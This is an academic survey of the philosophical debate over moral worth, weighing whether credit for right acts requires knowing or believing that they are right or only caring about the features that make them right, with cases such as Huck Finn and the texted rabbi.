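A defender of the features view can deny that Priya deserves full credit. Alison Hills has argued that being told an act is right isn't enough for moral worth, perhaps because it doesn't give a person understanding of why the act is right. Hills also describes Ron, an extremist who asks his rabbi whether to commit a murder. If the rabbi says no and Ron believes him, Ron knows that the murder would be wrong. If he also wants to do right, he seems to satisfy the Rightness Condition by not committing it. Sliwa responds that Ron is morally incompetent. That is true, but her condition mentions only concern and knowledge, so she needs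 to explain whether and how his incompetence affects the credit he gets.

We can also credit both Priya and Owen if we keep the sufficiency claim and drop the necessity claim. Priya then earns credit because she acts on her knowledge of what is right, and Owen earns it because he acts to save the girl, while the young man earns none. This doesn't require counting advice as a right-making feature. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against the claim that Owen's way is the only way to earn credit, but it gives us no reason to think that he earns none.

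### Texting the rabbi

Does credit depend on *knowledge*, or only on a well-founded belief that happens to be true? Philosophers often distinguish the two with examples named after Edmund Gettier. In Bertrand Russell's version, a woman looks at a clock that shows three and believes that it is three. It is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people would say that she doesn't know what time it is.

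Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, applies this to moral belief. William has lent Ava a weapon and is now pounding on her door in a fury, demanding it back. Ava isn't sure what to do, because the weapon is his property but he might hurt someone. She texts her rabbi, who is an excellent judge of such things, to ask whether returning it would be right. The rabbi answers "No". Ava concludes that the reasons to prevent harm are decisive and keeps the weapon, which is right.

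William then goes to Beth's house and demands another weapon, which he has lent her. Beth thinks the matter over as Ava did and sends the rabbi the same message. But just after the rabbi replied to Ava, a thief stole his phone. The thief flips a coin, it comes up tails, and he answers "No". Beth takes this to be the rabbi's advice, draws the same conclusion as Ava and keeps the weapon.

Ava knows that she is doing right. Beth has a true belief and good reason to hold it, but she lacks knowledge. Her belief depends on the falsehood that the rabbi wrote the message, and it could very easily have been false, since the coin might have come up heads. Under the Rightness Condition, Ava's act therefore has moral worth that Beth's lacks. Sinhababu thinks they deserve equal credit, because they faced the same problem and dealt with it in the same way, on equally good evidence. He concludes that moral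 worth doesn't require moral knowledge. His case also counts against J. J. Cunningham's view that a creditworthy agent must know how to respond to the reasons in front of her, because Ava also has knowledge that Beth lacks by Cunningham's standard.

Sliwa could point out that Beth knows she ought to ask the rabbi and take his advice seriously, and that the Rightness Condition can credit her for doing so. Sinhababu agrees, but Ava earns the same credit for asking, and the two women still seem to deserve equal credit for keeping the weapon. He adds that Ava was also lucky. If the thief had taken the phone a little earlier and his coin had come up heads, she would have handed the weapon over. The timing of the theft determines whether she had knowledge or made a lucky guess, but it hardly seems to affect how much credit she deserves.

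Sinhababu explains this by saying that moral worth depends on something deep inside the agent, which accidents in the outside world can't affect: "Moral worth is not so easily stolen away." This is too strong. If Beth's coin had come up heads, she would have returned the weapon, which would have been wrong, and a wrong act has no moral worth. She would have been just as conscientious, so an outside accident can deprive her of moral worth. But Sinhababu needs only the weaker claim that *among people who do the right thing*, such an accident makes no difference to the credit they deserve, and his case supports that claim well.

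Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that the story stops being a counterexample once we fill in the missing details, which he does in three ways. In the first, Ava and Beth simply accept whatever the rabbi tells them. Then neither deserves moral worth, because they have handed their own decision to someone who can make mistakes. Huang thinks deferring to an infallible adviser would be no better, since we would still question their moral integrity if they always followed the suggestions of an all-knowing moral AI. In the second, Beth asks for an explanation, as people normally do. She will soon notice if the thief is only flipping coins, and will stop trusting him. In the third, the thief has read enough moral philosophy to give convincing explanations. But then he knows about as much as the rabbi about what is right, and Beth may be justified in trusting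 him.

The first possibility doesn't help Sliwa, because she thinks that people can earn credit by following advice, and her dilemma for the features view depends on this. If Ava gets no credit although she wants to do right and knows that she is doing it, then the two requirements of the Rightness Condition are not sufficient for credit. Huang can accept this consistently, since he defends only the claim that knowledge is necessary, but he can't defend Sliwa's whole account this way. The second possibility changes the story. With a furious man at the door, Beth might well act on a one-word answer from somebody she has good reason to trust. A thief who has read moral philosophy can still flip a coin, which counts against the third possibility.

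In any case, the counterexample doesn't have to involve advice. Suppose that the woman with the stopped clock has promised to telephone a lonely friend at three. She sees the time, thinks "I ought to ring him now", and does so. Her belief that this is the right thing to do is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because it depends on the false assumption that the clock is working. Nobody would give her less credit for the call because of that, and Huang's worries about relying on other people's moral judgement don't apply to her.

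These cases count against requiring knowledge that one is acting rightly. They don't help Owen much, because Beth and the woman with the clock both *believe* that they are acting rightly, and act partly for that reason. Someone who sides with Ruth can require only a belief, or a reasonable belief, that the act is right, instead of knowledge.

Howard argues in *One Desire Too Many* that moral worth doesn't require even the belief that one acts rightly, by comparing it with other kinds of achievement. He imagines Renaldo, a brilliant footballer who is so humble, and has such high standards, that he doesn't believe any of his plays are great. He just tries to put the ball in the net. His plays are still great, and this is no accident. Similarly, a gifted songwriter may follow up a melody because it intrigues her, without ever thinking that it is beautiful.

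Renaldo's humility makes him an imperfect comparison. Greatness is far above the ordinary, so a modest player can sincerely deny that he has achieved it. Acting rightly is usually less exceptional, and a modest rescuer who says "anyone would have done it" probably still thinks that she did the right thing. The songwriter is more like Owen, since she attends to the melody and doesn't consider whether it is beautiful. But we admire her for her talent, and moral credit isn't obviously a reward for talent. At most, the comparison shows that people can reliably achieve something without thinking of it under that description. The two sides disagree about whether this is enough for moral credit.

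### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

Some philosophers think that Ruth's motive is actually worse than Owen's. Michael Smith made the charge in *The Moral Problem* (1994), in the course of an argument about what happens when people change their minds. Suppose that a town councillor intends to vote for a housing scheme, and a friend persuades her that it would be unjust to the present tenants. If she is a good person and not weak-willed, she will now want to vote against it. Smith asks why her motivation follows her judgement so reliably, and argues roughly as follows:

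1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, what she wants to do changes accordingly.
2. Either moral judgements motivate rational people by themselves, or she has a separate, standing desire to do whatever is right.
3. If it is the standing desire, she cares about justice to the tenants only as a way of doing what is right.
4. But good people care about such things for their own sake.
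5. So moral judgements motivate rational people by themselves.

Philosophers call this conclusion *judgement internalism*. The third and fourth steps are the ones that matter for Ruth. Smith says that good people care directly about honesty, justice, equality and the happiness of their children and friends. He thinks someone who cares about these only because they are right makes a *fetish* of rightness. Such a person has the *de dicto* concern that Arpaly gave to Diana.

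Smith supports the charge with an example from Bernard Williams, which *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* (Howard 2021) also discusses. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. An impartial moral theory might permit him to save his wife, for instance because everyone could accept a rule that allowed it. But Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he has to consult the theory before he jumps in. It should be enough for him that she is his wife and she is drowning.

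The example suggests that something is wrong with caring about rightness as such, but it doesn't explain what. Howard's explanation is that calling an act right gives a verdict on the reasons for and against it, much as calling someone tall says something about her height. Tallness doesn't itself have a height, and on this view rightness has no value beyond the reasons it sums up. A person who wants rightness for its own sake is therefore like an athlete who wants a cheap plastic trophy and doesn't care whether she is the champion.

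It can be sensible to care about a verdict even when one can't check what it is based on. A parent may insist on a car seat with a safety certificate without knowing how anyone tested it. She would be foolish to ignore the certificate, even though she doesn't want it for its own sake. Similarly, wanting to do right may be useful to someone who can't yet tell what matters most.

Ron Aboodi develops this kind of reply in *One Thought Too Few* (2017), and Ava's case illustrates it well. She cares about the people William might hurt and about respecting his property. Neither concern settles which should prevail or moves her to find out, but a desire to do whatever is right gives her a reason to stop and ask. If she were uncertain only about the facts, wanting to know what William is going to do with the weapon would be enough. But she may know everything about his plans and still wonder whether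 the risk outweighs his claim to his property, and it is hard to see how she could wonder about that without some moral concept. If so, a being with only Owen's kind of concern couldn't ask Ava's question, although it could still save a drowning girl.

A desire to do right can also make up for weak affections. Vanessa Carbonell and Thomas Hurka defend mixed motives, in which someone cares about what makes an act right and also about its being right. A man who loves his mother may, after a long week, be unable to face visiting her in hospital until the thought that he ought to go gets him there. *One Desire Too Many* accepts that a desire for rightness is valuable in such cases, but only as a means, because it helps people do what they should have wanted to do anyway. This is a much milder criticism than Smith's. Howard suspects that Smith and Williams should defend the view that acting *only*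 on a desire for rightness is incompatible with moral worth.

One way to want to do right without loving people any less is to want to be the kind of person who wants what is right. David Copp and James Dreier have used second-order desires of this kind to answer Smith's argument from changes of mind. When the councillor accepts that the scheme is unjust, her wish to have the right desires leads her to start caring about the tenants, and she may then do so for their own sake. If this is psychologically possible, as it seems to be, Smith's third step is false.

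Herman answers that duty can stay in the background. Williams's husband can act purely out of love for his wife, and his sense of duty need only stop him if saving her would be wrong, say because he could do it only by drowning somebody else. This removes the unwanted thought at the moment of rescue. However, as Herman later acknowledged, it doesn't satisfy critics who want to know why a rescue from love should have no moral worth. If the husband's sense of duty only permits the rescue, it isn't his motive. He doesn't get credit under Sliwa's condition either, since it requires his knowledge that he is acting rightly to be part of his motive.

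Howard suggests another compromise at the end of *One Desire Too Many*. He argues that a motive has two parts, a fact that the person responds to and a goal. Two people may respond to the same fact, that the Chicago Cubs are playing, by going to the stadium, one hoping to see them win and the other to see them lose. Sliwa could be right about the fact and Smith about the goal. Ruth would then go into the water because it is right to do so, but her aim would be to save the girl's life. That sounds much more like a normal conscientious person than someone whose ultimate aim is to act rightly. Howard isn't sure the view will work, and it would leave Owen without credit because it still requires Ruth to know or believe that she acts rightly.

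### A third way of wanting to do what is right

In *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, Howard tries to find a desire to do right that people like Owen also have. He starts from the grammar of sentences about desire. "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger" could mean that Jules wants the particular burger in front of him, which is a Big Kahuna burger whether he realises it or not. It could also mean that he wants something he thinks of as a Big Kahuna burger. The linguist Janet Fodor noticed a third possibility. Suppose a pineapple slice and hibiscus sauce make a burger a Big Kahuna burger. Jules has never heard the name, but he once tried one and now craves any burger with those two ingredients. He has no particular burger in mind and doesn't think of what he wants as a Big Kahuna burger, but it is still true that he wants one.

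"Jules wants to do what is right" can be true in the same three ways. He may want to do a particular act that happens to be right, or he may want to do what he thinks of as right. In the third sense, which Fodor calls *nonspecific*, he wants to do acts of a certain kind because of the features that make them right, even if he doesn't think of them as right.

Howard calls the first of these meanings *de re*, but it is much weaker than the *de re* concern Arpaly describes. Kant's grocer has *de re* concern in Howard's sense, since he wants to charge this customer a fair price and doing so is right. Deirdre de Rey cares about the things that matter morally, which is much closer to Howard's third meaning.

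Howard thinks the third kind of desire has the advantages of the other two without their drawbacks. It can't lead Jules to want wrong acts in the mistaken belief that they are right, because what he wants has to be right in fact. It excludes the grocer, who isn't drawn to fair dealing in general. It also shows a kind of concern for morality without making a fetish of rightness, because Jules is responding to the fairness or kindness of what he does. Jules might still want to do acts of this kind only so that people will praise him, so Howard counts only desires that don't serve some further purpose.

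The proposal rests on a disputable view about when it is true to say that somebody wants something, and Howard doesn't fully endorse it in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*. It is also more demanding than it first seems. An act is right only if its good features outweigh whatever counts against it, and Howard requires Jules to be attracted to right acts because their good features are *sufficient* in this way. Owen can't meet this standard just by wanting to save drowning children. He would also have to lose the desire to go in when something more important counted against it, for example if he were holding a rope that kept two other children afloat. Perhaps he could do this just by caring about all three children, with no thought of right and wrong, but one successful rescue wouldn't show that he could.

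## Whether acting well is an accident without moral thought

Owen cared about the girl, and her danger happened to be what made the rescue right. Perhaps, then, he did the right thing by accident, and nobody deserves credit for an accident. Johnson King (2018) develops this worry into the strongest argument for requiring moral thought. The argument appears in "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing", a chapter of *Trying to Act Rightly* that she later published as a paper.

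Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, adapts one of her cases. Dora goes to a concert because she wrongly believes that the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would come, and the promise makes it right for her to go. When she sees her friend there, she realises that she has kept her promise by accident. Her charitable motive reflects well on her, but she deserves no credit for doing the right thing.

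Dora had no idea that she was keeping a promise. Johnson King's published paper defends the general principle that a person performs an act of any given kind accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing so. This implies that Dora kept her promise accidentally. *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* (Cunningham 2021) calls this principle Johnson King's Principle. On Johnson King's account, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent was trying to act rightly and succeeded. Trying to act rightly consists of wanting for its own sake to do whatever is right, thinking about what that is, and doing what one takes to be right because it is right.

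Applied to Owen, the argument runs like this:

1. A person earns moral credit for a right act only if it is no accident that she does right.
2. Someone who acts only on right-making features isn't trying to do right.
3. If someone does right without trying to, it is an accident that she does right.
4. So someone who acts only on right-making features earns no moral credit.

This leaves room for other kinds of praise. Owen was trying to save the girl's life, so he didn't save it by accident, and he can deserve credit for that. Johnson King also holds that a person with stronger concern for what matters has a more praiseworthy character. But she denies that such concern makes anyone more praiseworthy *for acting rightly*. One might wonder how much praise Owen loses if he still gets credit for saving the girl's life and for caring about it.

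Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, note that Johnson King requires only that agents believe they are acting rightly, while Sliwa requires that they know it. Suppose that Ruth is a poor swimmer and doubts that she can reach the girl. As she sets out, she doesn't know that she is rescuing the girl. If that is the right thing to do, she doesn't know that she is doing the right thing. Yet if she succeeds, she surely deserves credit. Singh mentions the possible reply that the right thing may just be to try as hard as she can, and Ruth does know that she is trying.

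### Testing the premises

Nearly everyone in the debate, including Arpaly and Markovits, accepts the first premise, but it can't rule out every kind of luck. In *Moral Worth, Moral Awareness, and Virtuous Motives*, a master's thesis, Lorentzon (2021) imagines Harold, a morally perfect man who is paralysed until a bolt of lightning frees him for a day. He spends the day doing right, and his great luck in getting the chance doesn't reduce the credit he deserves. The kind of accident that matters must therefore be in the connection between a person's motive and the rightness of what she does.

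Owen fits the second premise, since he never thought about whether he was acting rightly. Someone like him might "want to do what is right" on Howard's nonspecific reading of the phrase, but that isn't what Johnson King means by trying.

The third premise is much less secure. Johnson King notes that "deliberate" and "accidental" are contraries, so nobody can do the same thing both deliberately and accidentally. But contraries can both be false, as "hot" and "cold" are both false of lukewarm water. A postman who walks ten miles a day wears out his shoes. He doesn't do it deliberately, but he doesn't do it by accident either, since he knows it is happening. Owen may be in the same position, since he very likely knew that he was doing right. If so, Johnson King's Principle doesn't imply that he did right by accident.

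The principle applies to Huckleberry Finn, if he is convinced that he is doing wrong, and to any being with no concept of rightness, but it has counterexamples. Cunningham describes Johan, a highly skilled portrait painter who thinks that only paintings of nature can be beautiful. Johan's portraits are beautiful because of his skill, so their beauty is no accident, even though he would deny that they are beautiful.

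Wrongdoing provides another kind of counterexample. Tal and Tierney observe that a person who votes for a dangerous politician without bothering to find out about him does wrong, and does so non-accidentally, because her act comes from a lack of concern. She may have no idea that she is doing wrong. If a lack of concern can make a wrong act non-accidental in this way, we need a reason to think that Owen's concern for the girl can't do the same for a right one. Johnson King could restrict the principle to moral credit, but then she would need a separate argument for it there.

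### Three kinds of accident

Philosophers who say that Owen does right by accident may mean at least three different things by "accident":

- *unreliable*: the agent's motive could easily have led her to do wrong;
- *unintended*: she wasn't trying to do right;
- *unexplained*: what makes the act right doesn't explain why she did it.

Herman's example of the helper and the art thief suggests that sympathy is unreliable. Sliwa gives a similar example, in which Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to save her from embarrassment, and asks what Jean would have done if the only way to prevent the embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, replies that very few people's helpful desires are so indiscriminate. Someone who would gladly help a friend set up a computer won't necessarily help her set off a nuclear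 bomb. Isserow takes the real worry to be that Jean's motive doesn't *guarantee* that she would stop at murder. But a sense of duty gives no such guarantee either, since a dutiful person who believes that helping others matters more than respecting property may carry the painting to the thief's van.

So if "accident" means unreliability, the third premise is false. On that reading, whether someone does right by accident depends on how well her concerns or moral beliefs track what is right, and either Ruth or Owen could be reliable or unreliable. Reliability is also the wrong requirement. Lorentzon imagines Denise, born with an irresistible urge to obey a certain kind of machine. She doesn't know that the machine is indestructible and always gives correct moral advice, so she will never go wrong. She is perfectly reliable but still seems to do right by accident. Isserow concludes that we should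 instead require competent action from morally relevant concerns, which both Kantians and some of their rivals can accept.

If "accident" means that doing right was unintended, the third premise is true by definition. But the first premise then means that nobody earns credit for doing right unless she was trying to do right. Anyone who wants to credit Owen will reject that, and the observation that accidents earn no credit no longer supports it. Dora's case doesn't support it either. She wasn't trying to do right, but she also wasn't responding to the promise that made it right to go.

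If "accident" means that what makes the act right doesn't explain why the agent did it, then Dora and Kant's grocer do right by accident, but Owen doesn't. Markovits has this kind of explanatory connection in mind when she says that acting on right-making reasons is no coincidence.

Johnson King argues against Markovits with a case she borrows from Wayne Riggs, which Lorentzon retells. Emilia has been fleeing a gang of vampires all night. She runs into an open field and collapses, and just as they reach her the sun comes up and burns them to death. Running into the field made her act one of luring the vampires to their deaths, and she ran there on purpose, but she lured them to their deaths by accident. So a person can act on a feature that makes her act one of a certain kind and still perform an act of that kind only by accident.

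This isn't a close parallel to the rescue. The vampires died because the field was exposed to the sunrise, but Emilia ran there just to get away. Owen acted on the fact that gave him most reason to go in.

A better objection is that there may be no single answer to what makes an act right. Johnson King points out that right-making features depend on further features. A policy might be right because it is fair, and fair because it distributes benefits on reasonable grounds, perhaps by giving most to those in greatest need. She sees nothing special about the features immediately below rightness. If someone can earn credit by acting for the sake of fairness, it is hard to see why they couldn't earn it by acting for the sake of rightness, one level up. This is a good argument for giving Ruth credit, but it doesn't show that Owen deserves none.

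### Acting on moral reasons as moral reasons

Several philosophers have proposed conditions that fall between the features view and the rightness view. To compare them, suppose that a nurse called Tess is allowed to give an elderly patient an injection if she thinks he needs it. It would help him slightly but hurt him a lot. Tess withholds it because it would hurt him, without asking whether this is right. If it is right, she earns credit on the features view but not on Johnson King's.

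Singh thinks that acting on the right facts isn't enough for credit. He imagines a surgeon, Jack, who sees a snake bite a stranger and cuts near the wound to drain the venom. In one version, Jack is simply interested in draining venom from wounds. In another, he is interested in saving lives in just the same way, seeing nothing morally significant about saving them and not caring about doing right. A defender of the features view can deny Jack credit in the first version because draining venom has no moral importance in itself, but saving a life does. Singh argues that Jack still deserves no credit for doing right in the second version, because the two cases are morally the same from Jack's point of view, and he is merely lucky that what interests him matters.

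Jack's interest in saving lives is hard to interpret. If it is like an interest in collecting stamps, he doesn't care about the stranger, and Arpaly can deny him credit for that reason. If he wants the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake, he is much more like Owen, and it is not obvious that he deserves no credit. If Jack is lucky to be interested in something that matters, Ruth may be just as lucky to care about rightness.

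Singh's case of Anna is a bigger problem for the features view. Anna can either tell a friend a painful truth or lie to spare the friend's feelings. She cares deeply about honesty and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without hesitation. This is right on balance, and it is right because it is the truth. But Anna would have told the truth just as quickly if it had been trivial and devastating. Singh says she lacks concern for what the balance of moral reasons favours.

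Caring about rightness isn't enough either. Simon helps a friend move house because it is right, but he thinks doing right consists in benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies. Like Ron the extremist, he does right for the sake of rightness but badly misunderstands it.

Singh therefore proposes that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it for sufficient moral reasons "as such". Reasons are *sufficient* if they are strong enough to make the act right. The agent acts on them *as such* if they move her because she takes them to be sufficient moral reasons. Her concern for doing right guides which reasons she acts on, but it isn't one of those reasons.

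Tess earns credit on this account only if her patient's pain moves her because she takes it to be a good enough moral reason to withhold the drug. She needn't think this consciously. Singh suggests that even Huck tacitly treats Jim's personhood as a moral reason, whatever he tells himself. But if Tess just can't bear to see people in pain, and this is unconnected to any moral concern, she gets no credit for doing right.

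Singh keeps requirement (c), the possession of moral concepts, because a person needs them to take anything to count morally. He also keeps much of (b), the general capacity to judge, since Tess must be able to weigh moral reasons. He would rather not require (a), knowledge that this particular act is right, although taking one's reasons to be sufficient to make an act right is very close to believing that the act is right.

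If Anna cared about her friend's feelings as well as about honesty, she might be able to weigh one against the other without asking which act was right. Arpaly, as Singh acknowledges, denies that moral deliberation requires a concern for doing right. Tess seems able to decide this way easily, because she cares about both the pain and the benefit for the patient's sake. It is less clear how Anna could compare honesty with kindness just by caring about both, since she may care about one more than it deserves.

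### Knowing how to respond to reasons

Cunningham agrees that someone can act on the right feature and still do right by accident. In Cunningham's example, Lucy has promised her partner that she will take the children to school, but she also has an unimportant work meeting. Without deliberating, she does the school run because she promised. But if she had thought it through, she would have said that work meetings generally come before family promises, even when missing the meeting would be only mildly awkward. She would have made an exception here because she would enjoy the morning with her children. Her decision reflects this confused understanding of promises, so Cunningham gives her no credit for doing right.

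One could object that Lucy's own enjoyment is then part of her reason for going, so she isn't acting purely on her promise and the features view needn't give her full credit. Cunningham thinks this confuses her reasons with the principles she uses to weigh them. The distinction is sound but hard to apply to someone who doesn't deliberate. If Lucy would have gone even if she had expected to hate it, her strange theory of promises had little to do with her decision, and denying her credit seems harsh.

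On Cunningham's *Know How View*, an agent earns credit when she acts on the reasons that make her act right and, in doing so, exercises her knowledge of how to respond to reasons of that type. These types include reasons of honesty, promise-keeping and doing good to others. She can have this knowledge without being an expert, just as a person can know how to ride a bicycle and still fall off on rough ground.

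Tess must therefore know how to respond to facts about other people's pain. She probably does if she would also give a painful injection to save a patient's life, and wouldn't let a patient suffer while she finished her coffee. If she would withhold every vaccine because needles sting, she doesn't know how to respond, and she earns no credit even when withholding a drug is right.

Cunningham clearly drops requirement (a). He thinks that Huck, as Arpaly describes him, deserves no more credit than Lucy, because Huck treats Jim's personhood as less important than Miss Watson's property rights. But Cunningham imagines a more reflective Huck, who concludes that helping Jim is morally wrong but that he should do it anyway, because Jim is a person and morality isn't always the most important thing. Cunningham gives this Huck credit, because he weighs the reasons correctly and is mistaken only in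 thinking that they aren't moral ones. The example depends on there being something a person ought to do overall, apart from what she morally ought to do, and Cunningham admits that some philosophers deny this.

Cunningham keeps requirement (b) in a weaker form, since Tess needs practical skill with one type of reason, not a general capacity to judge right and wrong. It is less certain whether he keeps (c). Even the reflective Huck has moral concepts, though he misapplies them. Cunningham requires agents to register the significance of their reasons, and he says in his last footnote that his view probably commits him to some constraint on how agents conceive of those reasons. That constraint might require them to have the concept of a reason, for example, but not the concept of rightness.

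Cunningham also has to distinguish know-how from mere reliability. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes to help, but John is a masochist who is enjoying himself. Another housemate, Tom, hears her on the stairs and shoots John with a pellet gun as a joke, so that John does need help. Tom can be counted on to do this sort of thing, so Daisy's response is reliable, but Cunningham thinks it is only luck that she is right to go. His solution is that know-how is essentially successful, meaning that nobody exercises her knowledge of how to play a fugue unless she succeeds in playing it. This doesn't explain Daisy's case, because once Tom has fired, she succeeds in responding correctly. Cunningham can say that she isn't exercising know-how, but the success condition doesn't show this. Anyone who gave Beth full credit after the thief answered her message might well give it to Daisy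 too.

### Recognition without a moral motive

Lorentzon separates what an agent cares about from what she recognises. On the *Moral Concept View*, an act has moral worth only if the agent cares about something moral, such as doing right. On the *Non-Moral Concept View*, she should care about the features that make the act right, and her concern need not involve any moral concept. Lorentzon prefers the second view as an account of motives. He uses "moral worth" to mean the greatest praise that an act of a given kind can earn, and he thinks someone who helps another person only in order to do right deserves less than that.

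On the Non-Moral Concept View, however, Bob deserves credit for giving a stranger directions to save her time. His act is right, but he would put saving strangers' time first whatever else was at stake. Lorentzon concludes that Bob does right by accident, and he accepts Johnson King's claim that doing right non-accidentally requires some thought of morality. But he argues that the thought can be unconscious. His example is Earl, who hears a rustle in the jungle grass. Earl firmly believes that it is nothing, but he feels uneasy and walks around it, avoiding a venomous snake. Earl doesn't avoid the danger by accident, because he unconsciously recognised it and that recognition caused his unease.

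On Lorentzon's own condition, the agent must do the right thing out of concern for what makes it right, and her recognition of the relevant moral facts must explain her motivation. Tess can meet this condition without thinking about rightness. She unconsciously recognises that the patient's pain is a reason not to hurt him, and this recognition makes her care about his pain, so she withholds the drug.

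Lorentzon's account keeps requirement (c), because he insists that recognising a moral fact involves using a moral concept, such as goodness or normative force. It keeps (a) only in a weak form, as an unconscious awareness that may concern the force of the patient's pain rather than the rightness of withholding the drug. It does not require the general capacity in (b). Lorentzon rejects Alison Hills's stricter demand that agents explicitly recognise their reasons as moral ones, because it would deny full credit to people like his father, who makes him a sandwich unasked and without explicit moral thought.

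Lorentzon admits that we can imagine Huck with or without this unconscious recognition, and he gives credit only to the Huck who has it. But both might feel the same concern for Jim and tell the same lie, so it would be very hard to tell which one we were praising. Earl's case doesn't show that recognition requires a concept. A rabbit that bolts at the same rustle also avoids the snake non-accidentally, though it probably has no concept of danger. If the rabbit's fear can respond to danger without that concept, Tess's concern might respond to what matters about her patient's pain without a moral concept.

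## False moral beliefs, praise and blame

Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey behaved equally well until a clever teacher gave them the same false moral belief. Suppose he convinces them that obeying the law always comes first, and the law requires them to report a family hiding from a murderous regime. Diana reports the family because she wants to do whatever is right. Deirdre refuses because she cares about the family. Arpaly's main claim about the pair is that even before they met the teacher, when both acted rightly, at most one of them deserved credit for it.

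This is surprising because both of them seem to deserve credit, just as Ruth and Owen both seem to. Arpaly names Thomas Hurka and Jessica Isserow among the philosophers who think either kind of concern is sufficient for moral worth.

### The case for crediting both

In *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways*, Isserow (2020) proposes that, as far as motives are concerned, an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right or because of what makes it right. She adds that neither motive is better in itself, though one may be better in particular circumstances. For example, a husband who saves his drowning wife out of duty may deserve less credit than one who saves her out of love. She also assumes that a person who acts from duty is at least justified in believing that her act is right, so someone who gets her moral decisions from a horoscope earns no credit.

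Recent critics have mostly attacked Ruth's motive, so Isserow mostly defends it. Her main example is Schmuck Finn, who grew up as Huckleberry Finn did but has read some moral philosophy. The arguments against slavery convinced him, but he still despises black people and can't bring himself to value Jim's freedom for its own sake. He helps Jim escape only because he wants to do right. Isserow grants that Schmuck's character may be flawed, but she thinks he deserves praise for what he does, because he questioned his own feelings, judged them bad and overcame them. Many people who believe in equality also have to overcome prejudices they picked up in childhood.

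Isserow pictures a conscientious person as someone who keeps asking whether her principles are the right ones. For example, a conference organiser who wants to invite a friend to speak might wonder whether it would be fairer to invite a stranger whose work suits the theme better. Isserow denies that such a person makes a fetish of rightness, because the organiser isn't following rules for their own sake. She suspects that critics wrongly picture conscience as something like Jiminy Cricket in Disney's Pinocchio, a fixed store of rules for moments of temptation.

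Her conscientious person also recognises that other people's interests matter, and a critic could say that this recognition earns the credit, rather than the desire to do right. But Schmuck recognises that Jim's freedom matters without being moved by it. If Schmuck deserves any praise, it must be for his desire to do right.

Tal and Tierney reach a similar conclusion by looking at wrong acts. They argue that more than one kind of motive affects how much discredit a person deserves, and that the same is true of credit. This seems plausible. A man may hurt someone because he wants her to suffer, or because he enjoys doing what he knows is wrong, and either motive reflects badly on him.

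### Arpaly's argument

Arpaly calls any case in which someone does right for the right-making reasons, while believing that the act is wrong, a *Huck Finn case*. It needn't involve a crisis of conscience. Huge numbers of people think they should go to the gym and hardly ever do, and people can fail to live up to bad principles just as easily. Ted, who buys his friend Clarissa a drink although he thinks drinking is immoral, is a Huck Finn case. Her argument has eight steps:

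1. A motive that gives right acts moral worth never leads a person to do something blameworthy, as long as she acts on it honestly.
2. The desire to do right leads people to do wrong when they honestly believe that the wrong act is right.
3. So if the desire to do right gives acts moral worth, an honest belief that one is doing right excuses one from blame.
4. If believing that one is doing right excuses one from blame, believing that one is doing wrong "excuses" one from credit.
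5. If believing that one is doing wrong excuses one from credit, people in Huck Finn cases deserve no credit.
6. So if the desire to do right gives acts moral worth, people in Huck Finn cases deserve no credit.
7. If concern for what makes acts right gives them moral worth, people in Huck Finn cases do deserve credit.
8. So the two motives can't both give acts moral worth.

The first step comes from Kant's idea that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing. Arpaly also calls this idea "at least you tried". If maximising happiness were what made acts right, someone who did her honest best to maximise it but failed because she didn't understand economics wouldn't be to blame. An honest effort excludes what Arpaly calls shenanigans, such as self-deception, wishful thinking and ignorance that is the person's own fault.

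Arpaly supports the fourth step with two mistakes about pills. In the first, Eve gives Sasha poison, believing that it is vitamins. She isn't to blame, even if she isn't trying to help him and only wants him to like her. In the second, Eve gives Sasha vitamins, believing that they are poison. She deserves no credit, even if she isn't trying to hurt him and just enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Arpaly thinks that if moral ignorance excuses people at all, it must work in the same way. So if Eve's belief that she is doing right can save her from blame, her belief that she is doing wrong can deprive her of credit.

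The argument leaves open which motive to give up. Sliwa, who already denies that Huck's lie has moral worth, can accept all eight steps and side with Ruth, while Arpaly sides with Owen.

### Can a good motive lead to blameworthy acts?

Isserow points out that love and sympathy can lead people astray just as a misguided conscience can. For example, a father who can't bear to see his daughter frightened at the doctor's might let her miss a vaccination, and eventually become too protective to let her take any risks. People don't conclude from such cases that love is never a creditworthy motive.

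Arpaly can reply that the father cares about only part of what matters. On her view, someone who cared about everything that matters morally, in the right proportions, would never do anything blameworthy unless something strange was going on. This reply protects the first step, but it makes full credit hard to earn. If Owen cared only about the drowning girl, his concern could lead him to do something terrible. By Arpaly's own standard, he earns full credit for it only if he also cares about many other things that matter morally.

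If Owen's side can add further concerns, Ruth's side may want to add moral knowledge to the desire to do right, as Sliwa does. The two together never lead anyone to do wrong. A sincere Nazi has the desire without the knowledge, so Sliwa can blame him and still give Ruth credit. Arpaly would probably object that knowledge is not part of what makes a person's will good. She likens intelligence to strength and money, which help a good person do good but don't make her any better. But Sliwa's condition is about whether an act deserves credit, not how good the person is.

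Isserow's requirement of justified belief gives her another way to resist the argument. If a person earns credit for acting from duty only when she has good grounds for her moral belief, then in the third step only a justified belief that one is doing right should excuse one from blame, and in the fourth only a justified belief that one is doing wrong should take away credit. Isserow doubts that real slaveholders were justified in thinking slavery permissible, since on some accounts of evidence they had excellent evidence against it. If Huck was no more justified in thinking that he ought to hand Jim over, he can still deserve credit. Arpaly could still run her argument on a version of Ted whose false belief about alcohol was well founded, but the result would be much less damaging.

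### Partial credit

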